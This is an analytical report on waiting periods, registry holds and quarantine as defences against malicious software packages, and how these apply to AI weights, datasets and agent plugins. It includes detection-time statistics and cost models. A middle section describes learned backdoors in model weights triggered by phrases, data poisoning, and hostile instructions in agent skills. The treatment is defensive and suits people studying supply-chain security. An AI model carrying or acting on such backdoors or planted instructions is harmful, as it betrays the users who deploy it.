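# Waiting periods and quarantine as defences against poisoned models and training data

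## What is being defended, and what a waiting period is supposed to do

In software security, a waiting period is a deliberate delay between the publication of a file and its use. Programmers build most software out of packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people write and put on public download services. Attackers have slipped malicious code into new releases of popular packages. Someone often notices such a release within days, so a user who waits before installing it can avoid it. People who download AI models, training data and add-ons for AI agents depend on strangers in much the same way. Whether a waiting period would protect them too depends on why it works for packages.

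On 8 September 2025 an attacker phished Josh Junon, a programmer known online as Qix, and took over his account on npm, the main download service for JavaScript packages. The attacker then published new versions of 18 packages, including chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. Together the packages have more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The new versions still did everything the old ones did, but in a web browser they also replaced the recipient's address in cryptocurrency payments with one of the attacker's before the user approved the transfer. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* later linked the attack, with medium confidence, to a North Korean group.

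Two hours is a fair figure for the detection delay, the time from upload until someone recognises a file as malicious. The exposure window, which runs until nobody can install the file any more, was probably longer for some of the packages. Most accounts put the poisoned versions online for about two hours, and Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) gives the window as 13:16 to roughly 15:15 UTC, but 15:15 is about when Junon acknowledged the compromise. npm removed debug "over the course of the day", according to the package's official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025). A second hijacked account served poisoned duckdb packages for seven to nine hours, according to Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025).

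Even two hours was enough, because much of the installing is automated. A software project usually lists the packages it needs and often accepts any recent version of each, so an automated build may fetch the newest version that fits. Update bots also watch for new releases and propose each one to the project's programmers as soon as it appears. GitHub says a malicious release can enter build pipelines within minutes, before a person or a scanner has looked at it. Wiz found the malicious code in at least 10% of the cloud environments it monitors.

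Most users still avoided the malicious versions. *We Got Lucky*, by Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, the security firm that spotted the attack, cites 2.6 billion weekly downloads for the packages and another firm's estimate that the malicious versions were downloaded 2.6 million times. At an even rate, 2.6 billion downloads a week is about 31 million in two hours, so at most one download in twelve or so fetched a malicious version. The rest were presumably of older versions, many of them because projects had pinned their dependencies, which means specifying the exact version or content hash to use (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). The projects at risk were those that installed the newest release immediately. A rule against installing versions less than a day old would have protected a project from the attack.

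According to Wiz, the attacker stole very little cryptocurrency. Eriksen thinks it was luck that the damage was not far worse, because the malicious code targeted only cryptocurrency, although the same access to company servers and build machines could have yielded cloud keys and other secrets.

### Registries, model hubs and what people download from them

A registry is a public service that hosts software packages for download. Besides npm, the best known is PyPI, the Python Package Index, which hosts over 700,000 projects. Anyone can open an account and upload, and for most of their history both registries made uploads installable almost immediately. A model hub does the same for AI models and datasets. On the largest, Hugging Face, people share them in repositories, which are folders that keep a history of every change. In this report, an artefact is anything a user downloads from a registry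 or model hub and uses.

The AI artefacts that matter here are weights, fine-tuning datasets and agent plugins. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Downloading a pretrained model mostly means downloading its weights. A fine-tuning dataset is a set of examples used to train an existing model a little further, towards a particular task or style. An agent plugin gives an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) new instructions or tools. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts third-party data, models and plugins among the dependencies that AI development adds to the ordinary software ones.

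Plugins are the least familiar of these as a security problem, because some contain no program at all. A "skill", for instance, can be a page of written instructions that the agent reads and follows, so a hostile sentence in it can have the same effect as hostile code. Cal Paterson, a programmer, writes in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026) that with language models "markdown is now an executable file format", markdown being a simple notation for formatted text.

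### Three threats that need different defences

Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware stored in an unusual place. Some of the file formats used to save models can hold instructions as well as numbers. One is pickle, the default for weights from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that loading a pickle file can run whatever code its maker put there, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* points to a similar weakness in Keras, another library. The harm happens on loading, before the model has answered any questions, and the model itself may be good. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent this kind of attack.

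A learned backdoor survives the change of format because it is in the model's weights. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in its input. It then does what the attacker trained it to do, such as answering requests it would otherwise refuse. The file contains no malicious program for a virus scanner to match. NIST says that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding backdoors in weights requires new methods. It also cites research in which backdoors persisted after the user had fine-tuned the model and after additional safety training.

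Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker places examples in a dataset that the victim then trains on. One possible result is a learned backdoor, which is why people confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. An attacker who publishes a finished model can build in a backdoor directly, without tampering with anyone else's data. Poisoned data can also have other effects, such as making a coding assistant tend to suggest insecure code. The distinction matters for inspection because someone who downloads a dataset can check the examples before training on them, while someone who downloads weights usually has only the weights to examine.

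### Four kinds of delay

A cooldown is a rule that makes the user's tools refuse any release younger than a set age and take the newest one that is old enough. RubyGems' *How to delay new gem versions with cooldown* describes how this works for Ruby packages. It gives the main drawback as the delay to releases that repair security holes, which means users need a way to bypass the rule for urgent fixes. The Ruby tool reads a release's age from a timestamp that the server supplies, and it lets the release through if the timestamp is missing. Paterson adds that a cooldown in a project's settings does not protect a programmer who installs a package by hand, outside the project.

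The registry applies a publish-time hold, which covers everyone who installs from it. Since July 2026 npm has scanned each new package before anyone can install it, then released it, blocked it or kept it back for human review. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives the typical delay as about five minutes. Paterson would like the hold to last days, as it does in Debian, a Linux distribution in which a new package waits two to ten days before it moves into the "testing" collection. Paterson argues that publishing a file and distributing it are separate acts, which registries combined by historical accident. A long hold would need no settings on anyone's machine, and it would give maintainers time to notice a release they never made. Urgent repairs are again a difficulty, because if maintainers can skip the hold to publish one, so can an attacker with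 a maintainer's password.

npm also has an option with a confusingly similar name, "staged publishing", under which a release sits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor (GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes the procedure). This protects against a stolen upload key. It might not have saved chalk and debug, because by Eriksen's account the attacker had captured Junon's second factor as well and reset it.

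Quarantine starts from a suspicion about one artefact. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* describes a scheme that lets an administrator stop a reported project from being installed or changed by its owner, without deleting it, and restore it if the report proves wrong. In the first months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and cleared one. Because quarantine is reversible, a registry can act on a report before it is sure, which matters for a service that had one full-time security employee at the time. Quarantine can shorten the time between a report and the end of the exposure window, but not the detection delay. The PyPI scheme also blocks a whole project, so quarantining a package like chalk would block every sound older version along with the poisoned one.

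Staged adoption means giving a new version to a small group first and widening its use only if nothing goes wrong. One participant in a forum discussion of Paterson's essay argued that cooldowns already approximate this across the whole community, because cautious users put themselves in the later groups. The two are similar, but an organisation that stages its own adoption picks the first group and can watch it, while a user on a cooldown relies on strangers.

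### When waiting helps

A waiting period protects users from a malicious file only if someone examines the file during the wait, the examination can detect the harm, and the file does not change afterwards.

The dispute over cooldowns is mainly about who examines new releases. Paterson argues that people who wait are free-riding on those who don't, who get hacked and so raise the alarm. The practical worry is that if everybody waited, nobody would raise it. William Woodruff, whose 2025 essay made the case for cooldowns, replied that security companies do the looking, because finding malware first is good for business. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the exchange. The chalk and debug attack supports Woodruff's view, because Eriksen learned of it from alerts on Aikido's own monitoring system and then contacted Junon. Scanners that read a package without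 waiting for a victim will work just as well when every user waits. But where only use reveals the harm, Paterson's objection holds, and a delay for everyone only postpones the first injury. Anyone relying on a delay for a model or dataset therefore needs to know who is examining new uploads, and whether anyone has a reason to.

Even a careful examiner may miss malicious code during a waiting period. AWS says that in March 2025 the same North Korean group put a malicious file into a little-used npm package called typo-crypto. The code stayed inactive until it received an input beginning with a particular value. Amazon's team found it only while tracing an attack of March 2026, a year or more after the upload, so no cooldown of ordinary length would have helped. Few people had downloaded the package, and perhaps nobody had examined it closely. But AWS also describes malware that stays inactive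 unless it is running on a real programmer's machine rather than in a test environment, and attacks split among several packages, each harmless alone. GitHub argues for cooldowns but concedes that they do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A learned backdoor also stays inactive until it receives its trigger, but an analyst can't read the trigger condition in the weights, as one could in principle in the typo-crypto file.

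An artefact can also pass inspection and change later. PyPI found that it allowed this, since a project's owner, or anyone who had stolen the owner's credentials, could add new files to a release that was years old. A cooldown based on the age of the release would not have delayed those files. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, though it knows of no case in which an attacker had used this method. Users can protect themselves by pinning to a content hash, which a changed file will no longer match, but the hash covers only the file itself. AWS reports packages that fetch part of their behaviour from a server the attacker controls, so every installed copy can turn malicious at once without a new release. Datasets can have the same weakness if they consist of a list of web addresses. NIST warns that an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and change what they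 serve, and a hash of the list would still match. To detect the change, the publisher has to supply hashes of the content at each address, and whoever downloads the content has to check them.

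## Measuring how quickly malicious uploads are detected

Researchers and registries have measured how long malicious packages last before someone detects them, with results ranging from about three hours to about seven months. Most of this variation comes from timing different things on different sets of packages. A cooldown based on the wrong figure could be too short or too long by a factor of a thousand.

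### Report, removal and advisory

Early in 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. LiteLLM lets a program call many AI models through one interface, and Telnyx is a client for a telecommunications service. The attackers had obtained upload tokens through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The malware collected passwords and keys from machines that installed it. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives the timings.

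| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Whole exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

For both packages, about half the exposure window had passed before anyone reported the malware to PyPI. Someone may have recognised it a little earlier, so the time to the first report is an upper limit on the detection delay. The rest of the window was response time, which was longer for Telnyx even though no administrator had to act. PyPI automatically quarantines a project once it has enough reports, giving extra weight to those from people it trusts, and presumably it took almost two hours for enough of them to arrive.

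A public advisory, the database entry that warns others about a malicious upload, may appear well after the upload is removed. Researchers often use the advisory's date anyway because it is easy to look up, while they have to piece together removal times from accounts of each incident.

Time since upload is easily confused with time since a report. PyPI (2025) reports that it handled 66% of the year's malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24, and that the hardest took four days. That is a good record for more than 2,000 reports, but the wording implies that the times exclude the period before each report. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. If administrators removed it within an hour of hearing about it, PyPI's measure would still count this as a fast response.

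PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the security engineer's first year, charts both parts for 2024. It reports that the time malware spent on the index fell "from months-and-days to hours-and-minutes". The charts leave out nights and weekends because PyPI had no round-the-clock team. One removal over the 4 July holiday took 6,000 minutes, a little over four days. Some of the fall may come from reporters clearing out old malware first, since a report filed in January can concern a package uploaded years earlier.

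PyPI also used the LiteLLM attack to estimate how many people install whatever version is newest. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, and PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned. That estimate is consistent with LiteLLM's usual traffic of 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. At an even rate, there would have been 226,000 to 302,000 installs in the 152 minutes of the attack, and 119,000 is 39 to 53% of that. If the attack fell at a busy time of day, the true share is lower. The figure also describes installs, not projects, so a build server that reinstalls everything a hundred times a day is counted a hundred times.

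Even a much lower share would exceed the share for chalk and debug, where at most about one download in twelve fetched a malicious version. A likely reason is that npm writes a lock file by default, recording the exact versions in use, while pip, the standard Python installer, does not. Two hours of exposure can therefore do far more damage to one package's users than to another's.

### The survival curve

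To judge a cooldown, one needs to know how many malicious releases would outlast it, and an average doesn't tell you. The survival curve S(T) does. It is the share of malicious artefacts still undetected T days after upload:

S(T) = (number with a detection delay longer than T) ÷ (total number of malicious artefacts)

The curve S(t), the share of malicious uploads still undetected after t days, starts at 1 and never rises. The median delay is where it reaches one half. The mean delay is the area under the curve, so a few very slow cases can raise the mean a great deal without changing the median. A cooldown of T days keeps out a share of 1 − S(T) if the registry blocks each release as soon as someone detects it. Since registries need time to respond, using the exposure window instead of the detection delay to draw the curve is safer.

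In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) assembled the best recent data for such a curve while testing rules meant to flag hijacked packages. One set consists of 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. In every case the attacker had stolen a maintainer's credentials or upload token. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for 2.5 days at most. The other is a census of 4,229 malicious npm versions from GitHub's advisory database, covering April 2023 to September 2026, and it measures the time from upload to advisory. It includes only packages that already had a history of apparently harmless releases.

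The following shares come from subtracting Santos-Grueiro's figures from the total.

| Still online, or still without an advisory, after | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 releases, timed to removal | 12% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The same releases counted as 12 attacks | 17% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 4,229 npm versions, timed to advisory | 24% | 17% | 10% | under 1% |
| 507 of those versions, from packages with earlier signed evidence of origin | 55% | 52% | 22% | 0% |

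The 2% is a single release whose removal time is unknown, so it counts here as never removed. Of the other 40 removal times, 20 are upper limits, so the true curve may fall faster.

The seven-day figures of 2% and 17% differ partly because they measure the time to different events. Santos-Grueiro notes that advisories often follow removal, so many of the versions in the 17% were probably no longer installable. The samples also differ. The 41 releases come from publicly documented attacks, while the census includes every hijacked package with an advisory, well known or not. The share of malicious releases that a one-week cooldown would have let through lies somewhere between the two figures, and closer to 2% for a famous package.

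The census curve drops steeply and then flattens. Three quarters of the versions had an advisory within a day. Of those that still had none after a week, about 60% had none after a month. This is what one would expect if automated monitoring detects some malware at once and the rest goes unnoticed until somebody happens to find it. Each extra day of waiting adds much less protection once the easily detected malware has been caught.

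The bottom row of the table covers packages whose earlier releases carried a provenance attestation or a similar signed record of where they came from. Over half of their malicious versions had no advisory after a week. Counting by version is misleading here because two campaigns supply 70% of those versions. The row mainly reflects how long it took to write advisories for those two, so it is weak evidence that attacks on carefully run projects are harder to spot.

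Attackers often upload in bulk, and a batch tends to be caught or missed as a whole. The census contains 1,654 attacked packages but only 33 incidents. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) cites a single campaign that put 5,943 malicious packages on PyPI. For comparison, GitHub published about 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026. If a registry caught a batch that large within an hour, its survival curve for the year would look very good even if it had been slow to catch everything else. Counting attacks instead of releases avoids this distortion but leaves a very small sample. With 12 attacks, one more slow case would have doubled the share that lasted more than a week.

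### Why older figures are so much longer

The long estimate of detection time comes from *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 174 malicious packages uploaded to npm, PyPI and RubyGems between November 2015 and November 2019. An average of 209 days passed between upload and public advisory, well above the median of 67 days because some packages took much longer than most. The slowest case was an abandoned npm package called rpc-websocket, which an attacker had taken over. It took 1,216 days.

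Detection has surely become faster since Ohm and colleagues' figure of 67 days, because most of the commercial monitoring described earlier is recent, but comparing that figure with Santos-Grueiro's three hours can't show by how much. Ohm and colleagues measured the time until an advisory was published. Some 61% of their packages were typosquats, which have names resembling those of popular packages and aren't installed until somebody makes a typing error, whereas Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases all went straight to the existing users of a hijacked package. Ohm and colleagues' sample is also biased towards packages that stayed online for longer, since these were more likely to leave a copy somewhere. They knew of 469 malicious packages but obtained the code of only 174, often from mirrors and archives, because registries had deleted the originals.

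The date of an advisory depends on which database published it. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a system that gathers reports of malicious packages from many sources. It recorded 5,196 malicious PyPI packages more than a week before Snyk, a commercial vulnerability database, while its lead over OSV, a public database, was mostly less than a week. Two researchers could therefore time the same packages against different databases and get survival curves a week apart. PyPI may have removed many of the packages before the big databases listed them, so the lags don't show that the packages spread widely in the meantime, although the paper takes them as a sign of this. GitHub built its npm malware advisories on its own detection, but it takes those for other registries from a public list kept by the Open Source Security Foundation, as its *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains. A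 curve for PyPI drawn from GitHub's database would therefore include an extra step that a curve for npm would not.

Removal from the registry may not end the exposure either. Many organisations and some countries install from mirrors, copies of a registry on other servers. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) found 1,791 known malicious packages on PyPI mirrors. Over 72% of the reported packages stayed there for an extended period after discovery, and on the mirror run by Tsinghua University the figure was 89%. They also found that mirrors don't always copy deletions. A cooldown gives no lasting protection to someone who installs from such a mirror, because the malicious file stays available and eventually becomes old enough to pass. Anyone who keeps an internal copy of a registry, as large companies commonly do, has to make sure it deletes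 what the registry deletes.

### Reviews of famous attacks

Advocates of cooldowns mostly rely on short lists of well-known incidents. William Woodruff examined ten attacks in an essay and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. He concluded that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* looked at six packages hijacked or sabotaged in 2021 and 2022 and found delays from a few hours to eight days. JFrog sells a product that enforces waiting periods.

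GitHub justified its three-day default partly with a review of 21 incidents, which appears to come from daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*. According to the review, a seven-day delay would have blocked 11 of the incidents, shortened the exposure in two and had no effect on eight. These figures understate the delay's effectiveness because five of the eight did not involve malicious package releases. Four were attacks on other kinds of software or web service, including SolarWinds, and the fifth, Log4Shell, was an unintentional flaw in a legitimate library. Without these five, the delay would have blocked 11 of 16 incidents.

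The selection of cases has the opposite effect. As daniakash says, the 21 cases are the ones programmers are most likely to have heard of. Woodruff made a similar reservation in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, in a passage quoted by Willison, saying that the claim was about highly visible attacks with mass impact. An attack usually becomes famous because it hit a package with millions of users, and the most people watch such packages.

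The reviews also disagree about individual cases. In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc, an npm package, sabotaged it so that it overwrote files on Russian and Belarusian machines. JFrog says this took eight days to detect, while daniakash gives the exposure as weeks or more. The case therefore supports a 14-day cooldown if JFrog's figure is used, but counts against it if daniakash's is. With ten or twenty cases in total, reclassifying one shifts the result by ten or five percentage points.

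A larger analysis is on its way. At a conference in October 2026 Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, presented work that combines detection times from GitHub's advisories with npm download figures, and recommended a minimum age of eight days. Adding downloads is a real change of method. If wᵢ is the number of downloads of package i, the weighted curve is

S_w(T) = (sum of wᵢ over packages with a delay longer than T) ÷ (sum of all wᵢ)

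and it measures how much of the danger to a typical install remains after T days. An ordinary survival curve treats a typosquat with nine downloads and a release of axios, a very widely used JavaScript package, as equals. The weighted curve should fall faster if popular packages are caught sooner. It suits an organisation that uses mainstream packages and will reassure one that depends on obscure packages more than it should. The talk's abstract gives the eight-day threshold without the curve, so it doesn't say how much worse five days would be, or how much better twelve.

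### Malware that the curves leave out

Every one of these datasets consists of malware that somebody found. If a share u of malicious uploads is never found, the true survival curve is

true S(T) = u + (1 − u) × observed S(T)

and it levels off at u however long one waits. Suppose that one malicious version in ten escapes detection for good. The 17% that remained in the npm census after a week would then really be about 25%, and the share remaining after a year would be over 10% instead of under 1%.

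The value of u is unknown, but there are signs that it isn't negligible. *MalGuard* (2025) ran a new detector over all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI in about five weeks around the new year of 2025. Manual checks confirmed 113 as malicious, and PyPI removed 109 of them after they were reported. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a similar exercise on 91,949 packages, which found about two and a half malicious ones a day for 37 days. Some of these packages were only days old, and other people might have caught them soon afterwards, so the counts don't give a value for u. They do show that existing scanners don't catch everything, since another competent scanner found more malware. The counts also leave out any malware of a kind that no scanner looks for.

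Recent uploads look quicker to detect than they will turn out to have been, because the slow cases among them are still unknown. Ohm and colleagues, for example, last updated their collection in January 2020. A package uploaded in November 2019 could enter it only if somebody exposed it within about three months, whereas a package from 2015 had had four years to come to light. A chart of delay by upload date will therefore slope downwards even if detection isn't improving. The remedy is to leave out uploads that are too recent for the delay being measured. An estimate of S(30) should use only uploads that are well over 30 days old.

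Detection also depends on a few people. PyPI introduced a reporting system in February 2024, and in roughly its first six months 76 reporters used it, three of whom filed more than 200 reports each. If one of those three lost interest or funding, the survival curve would change even if the malware stayed the same.

Attackers can also change the detection curve. The pseudonymous programmer insanitybit (2025) objects in *on dependency cooldowns* that Woodruff's ten attacks happened when victims updated quickly, and that nobody knows how attackers would behave if everyone waited a week. The objection is valid but limited. Much of today's malware acts on installation and isn't designed to persist, presumably because it doesn't need to. Code that lies dormant for ten days would get past a seven-day cooldown if nobody recognised it in the meantime. But dormancy hides only what the code does when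 run, so scanners that read the code could still find it during those ten days. Cooldowns would probably make the curve flatter than the historical one without making it useless.

Whether a package is closely watched may matter more than any of this. Users had sent 13 reports about LiteLLM before PyPI quarantined it, two and a half hours after the upload. The credential-stealing package that *CHASE* mentions lasted about 44 months. It averaged fewer than 30 downloads a day, and its total of 37,100 was less than a third of the total for the malicious LiteLLM versions. If LiteLLM's downloads came at an even rate, about 60,000 copies had gone out before the first report, so the obscure package was caught after fewer downloads.

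Two cases prove little, and some downloads of any obscure package come from mirrors and scanners. Still, the comparison suggests that a week on the registry is little evidence that a package is safe if hardly anyone has looked at it in that time. It would be even weaker evidence for an obscure model or dataset, unless somebody scans it. A single package that goes undetected for years can also distort the average. Adding one that lasted 44 months to Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases would raise the mean exposure by about a month but leave the median at roughly three hours.

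### Event-stream and xz

Some attacks on popular packages have also lasted for weeks or months. In 2018 event-stream, an npm package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, was handed over by its author to a stranger who had asked to maintain it. The malicious code arrived in a second package, flatmap-stream, which event-stream had been changed to depend on. Ohm and colleagues report that the attacker encrypted the harmful part using the short description of one particular software package as the key, so that it could be decrypted only inside that package. The code also checked the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet before acting. Anywhere else, including on an analyst's test machine, it did nothing. By daniakash's figures, the attack was discovered after about two months.

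Malicious packages commonly test some condition before doing harm, and event-stream was an extreme case. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 41% of packages did this, checking for example the operating system or whether the program was in real use. A popular package has many users and is checked by many scanners, but that helps less when the code misbehaves for only one user. In event-stream's case, someone reading the file could still have noticed a block of encrypted data that didn't belong there.

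The attack on xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, took longer to prepare and was detected somewhat sooner. The attacker spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer, then released versions containing a backdoor in early 2024. The review by daniakash lists a duration of more than two years, which includes the time spent winning trust, while insanitybit gives five weeks, counted from the release. Cooldowns also count from the release, so five weeks is the relevant figure. A cooldown of one or two weeks would have ended before the backdoor was discovered.

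The xz backdoor was discovered because someone running the release noticed, and cared about, a small loss of speed. No scanner had flagged it. This is why insanitybit asks whether slower adoption would have meant fewer victims or only a later discovery. Slower adoption does mean fewer victims when scanners can recognise the malware, but the xz backdoor was not that kind. If every user had waited five weeks, nobody would have run the code during that time, and nobody could have noticed the slowdown until the sixth week.

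## Choosing how long to wait

Each extra day of a cooldown keeps out a few more malicious releases but also delays every legitimate one. The first day usually keeps out far more malicious releases than the thirtieth. The rule below for deciding when to stop waiting is this report's own, not a published standard.

Let a be the chance that an update is malicious, L the loss from installing a malicious one, and c the cost of each day's delay. If the registry removes malware as soon as someone detects it, the expected cost of installing an update at age T is

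expected cost = a·L·S(T) + c·T

Let f(T) be the share of all malicious releases that someone detects per day at age T, which is the steepness of the survival curve at that point. One more day of waiting saves about a·L·f(T) and costs c. So the rule is:

keep waiting while a·L·f(T) > c

Under this rule, a release becomes safer as it gets older only because somebody would probably have caught it by now if it were malicious. If f is near zero, as it would be for a dataset that nobody examines, passive waiting adds a loss of c each day and gives almost no protection, however long it lasts.

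The rule works when the detection rate falls steadily with age, as it roughly does for packages. If detections come in bursts, for instance because analysts are away over a weekend, one day without detections is no reason to stop waiting. It is then safer to calculate the expected cost for several waiting times and choose the one with the lowest.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1 update in 10,000 is malicious and that installing a malicious one costs $5 million. If every update is installed immediately, the expected loss is $500 per update. If 20% of malicious releases are still undetected after a week, so that S(7) = 0.2, waiting a week cuts the expected loss to $100, a saving of $400. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if delay costs less than about $57 a day per update.

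That calculation compares a week's wait only with no wait, so it doesn't show that a week is the best length. Most of the $400 may come from the first day. The next table keeps the same a and L and gives the saving from each day of waiting under three detection curves. Two come from Santos-Grueiro's data in the previous section. The third is an invented slow curve on which half of the remaining malware is detected every 67 days, the median delay that Ohm and colleagues found in their older collection.

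| Stretch of waiting | npm census, timed to advisory | 41 hijacked releases, timed to removal | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $380 a day | $440 a day | $5.15 a day |
| Days 2 to 7 | $5.83 a day | $8.33 a day | $4.96 a day |
| Days 8 to 30 | $1.52 a day | nothing | $4.28 a day |

If delay costs $10 a day, one day is the best of these lengths on both of the real curves. A week would be worse than a day but still far better than no wait. If delay costs $3 a day, a week is best.

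On the slow curve, a user whose delay costs $10 a day shouldn't wait, since the first day saves only about $5. A user whose delay costs $3 a day should wait about 53 days, but this lowers the expected cost only from $500 to about $448. Waiting therefore saves little or nothing when detection is slow, so a longer cooldown isn't necessarily the answer. The money may be better spent on examining the artefact, which raises f.

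The value of *a* is the hardest to estimate. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that npm had 25 million releases in September 2024. Santos-Grueiro's census found 4,229 malicious versions of previously harmless packages over about three and a half years. If npm gained 25 million releases in that time, about 1.7 in 10,000 were malicious. This supports only the order of magnitude, because the two figures cover different periods and a few campaigns account for many of the malicious versions.

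L depends on what the installing machine can reach. The critic insanitybit would rather run installers in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to stored passwords or the open internet, and finds it odd that package managers don't build this in. A sandbox lowers L, which shortens the wait that is worthwhile. If L is $500,000, the first day of waiting still saves $38 on the npm census curve, but each of the next six days saves only 58 cents.

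By 2002 system administrators faced a similar choice about security patches, which might be faulty and break the machine. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) modelled the risk of a bad patch as falling with time, while other people tried it, and the risk of a break-in as rising. They advised patching where the two curves cross. If the break-in curve shows the risk accumulated so far, total risk is not generally lowest at the crossing point. It is lowest where one curve falls as fast as the other rises, which is why the rule above compares rates. They also looked at how long vendors took to withdraw or reissue bad patches, and LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002) quotes their advice to patch at either ten or thirty days, where the curve bends.

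### The settings people use

Current tools wait between two hours and three weeks. Most of the details below come from Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers. pnpm is an alternative installer for npm packages. Dependabot, Renovate and Snyk automatically propose updates to a project's programmers.

| Tool | Wait | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, a code editor | 2 hours | automatic updates of extensions, except those from certain trusted publishers |
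| pnpm | 1 day | every package version it selects, including the dependencies of dependencies |
| Dependabot | 3 days | proposals for routine updates |
| Renovate, in its "best practices" configuration | 3 days | proposals for npm updates |
| Snyk | 21 days, which users can't change | automatic upgrade proposals |

pnpm switched its delay on by default in version 11. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives the reason: malware is usually detected quickly, so 24 hours will most likely be enough. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calls 12 hours an aggressive lower bound and a week the common recommendation.

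Famous attacks are weaker evidence for a seven-day wait than its popularity suggests. In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (2026), Bruno Jurković, who set up a seven-day rule at a company, listed five hijacks from 2026 with good timelines. The registries took between 42 minutes and 4 hours 35 minutes to pull the malicious versions, so a one-day wait would have stopped all five. The other six days protect against slower cases, such as the PyPI removal that took four days over a holiday, or the 7% of the npm census that received an advisory between the first day and the seventh. On the figures in the example, that extra protection is worth about $35 per update.

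Extending the wait from 7 days to Snyk's 21 saves still less. In the npm census, the share without an advisory fell from 17% to 10% between day 7 and day 30, so the extra 14 days can save at most another $35 in total.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined what programmers chose for themselves. It covered the 1,462 of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (9%) adopted a cooldown between July 2025, when Dependabot introduced the feature, and the end of April 2026, and none of them permanently dropped it.

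One repository can set separate delays for npm, Python and so on, and the researchers counted 244 general delays. Of these, 64% were seven days, and the rest ranged from 2 to 42 days. Projects later changed a delay six times, each time raising it from three or four days to seven.

Much of this apparent consensus may come from one tool. Tanaka and colleagues could identify a motive for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and 83 of those involved security. In 43 cases the programmers were responding to a warning from a security linter, a program that checks configuration files for risky settings. Tanaka and colleagues name the linter zizmor, which according to Nesbitt flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days by default. Many projects may have chosen seven days just to silence the warning. Tanaka and colleagues say their data don't show any period to be optimal.

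The 9% is also out of date as a measure of coverage. In August 2026, after the study ended, Dependabot made a three-day cooldown the default for everyone who doesn't choose another period or opt out (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*).

### If everyone waited

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson grants that waiting helps the person who does it, but objects to making it standard practice, doubting that this could be sustainable or moral.

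If everyone waits, scanners still contribute their part of f, but the part that comes from victims is postponed. Suppose victims made half of the first week's detections in the worked example. If everyone waited a week, 60% of malicious releases would remain afterwards instead of 20%. The wait would then save $200 per update instead of $400, and would pay only if delay cost less than about $29 a day.

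The evidence is mixed for Woodruff's reply that security companies look for malicious releases. Among Jurković's five cases, the security firm StepSecurity reported the hijacked TanStack packages, which are widely used to build web pages, 26 minutes after the first malicious version was published. But with Lightning, a Python library for training AI models, the project's own community raised the alarm. So Woodruff is right about some attacks, perhaps most, but nobody has published a count of how many detections depended on there being a victim.

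In practice, users wait for different lengths of time. A pnpm user on the default setting installs a release two days before Dependabot proposes it to other users, and six days before a user who follows the common advice. Datadog found in February 2026 that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Some users will continue to install releases early for a long time, though fewer will do so as default waiting periods spread.

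The moral complaint is weaker than it sounds, because someone who waits doesn't make an attack on an early user any more likely to succeed. At most, the alarm may come slightly later because there is one fewer potential victim to raise it. Paterson's practical complaint, that the setting has to be configured correctly in each project and each tool separately, has turned out to be more serious, as the Nx case below shows.

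### If attackers wait too

insanitybit raises the other standard objection, that attackers would adapt to slower updates. Datadog, which recommends cooldowns, agrees that patient attackers may delay their code and adds that malware that doesn't run on installation takes longer to discover.

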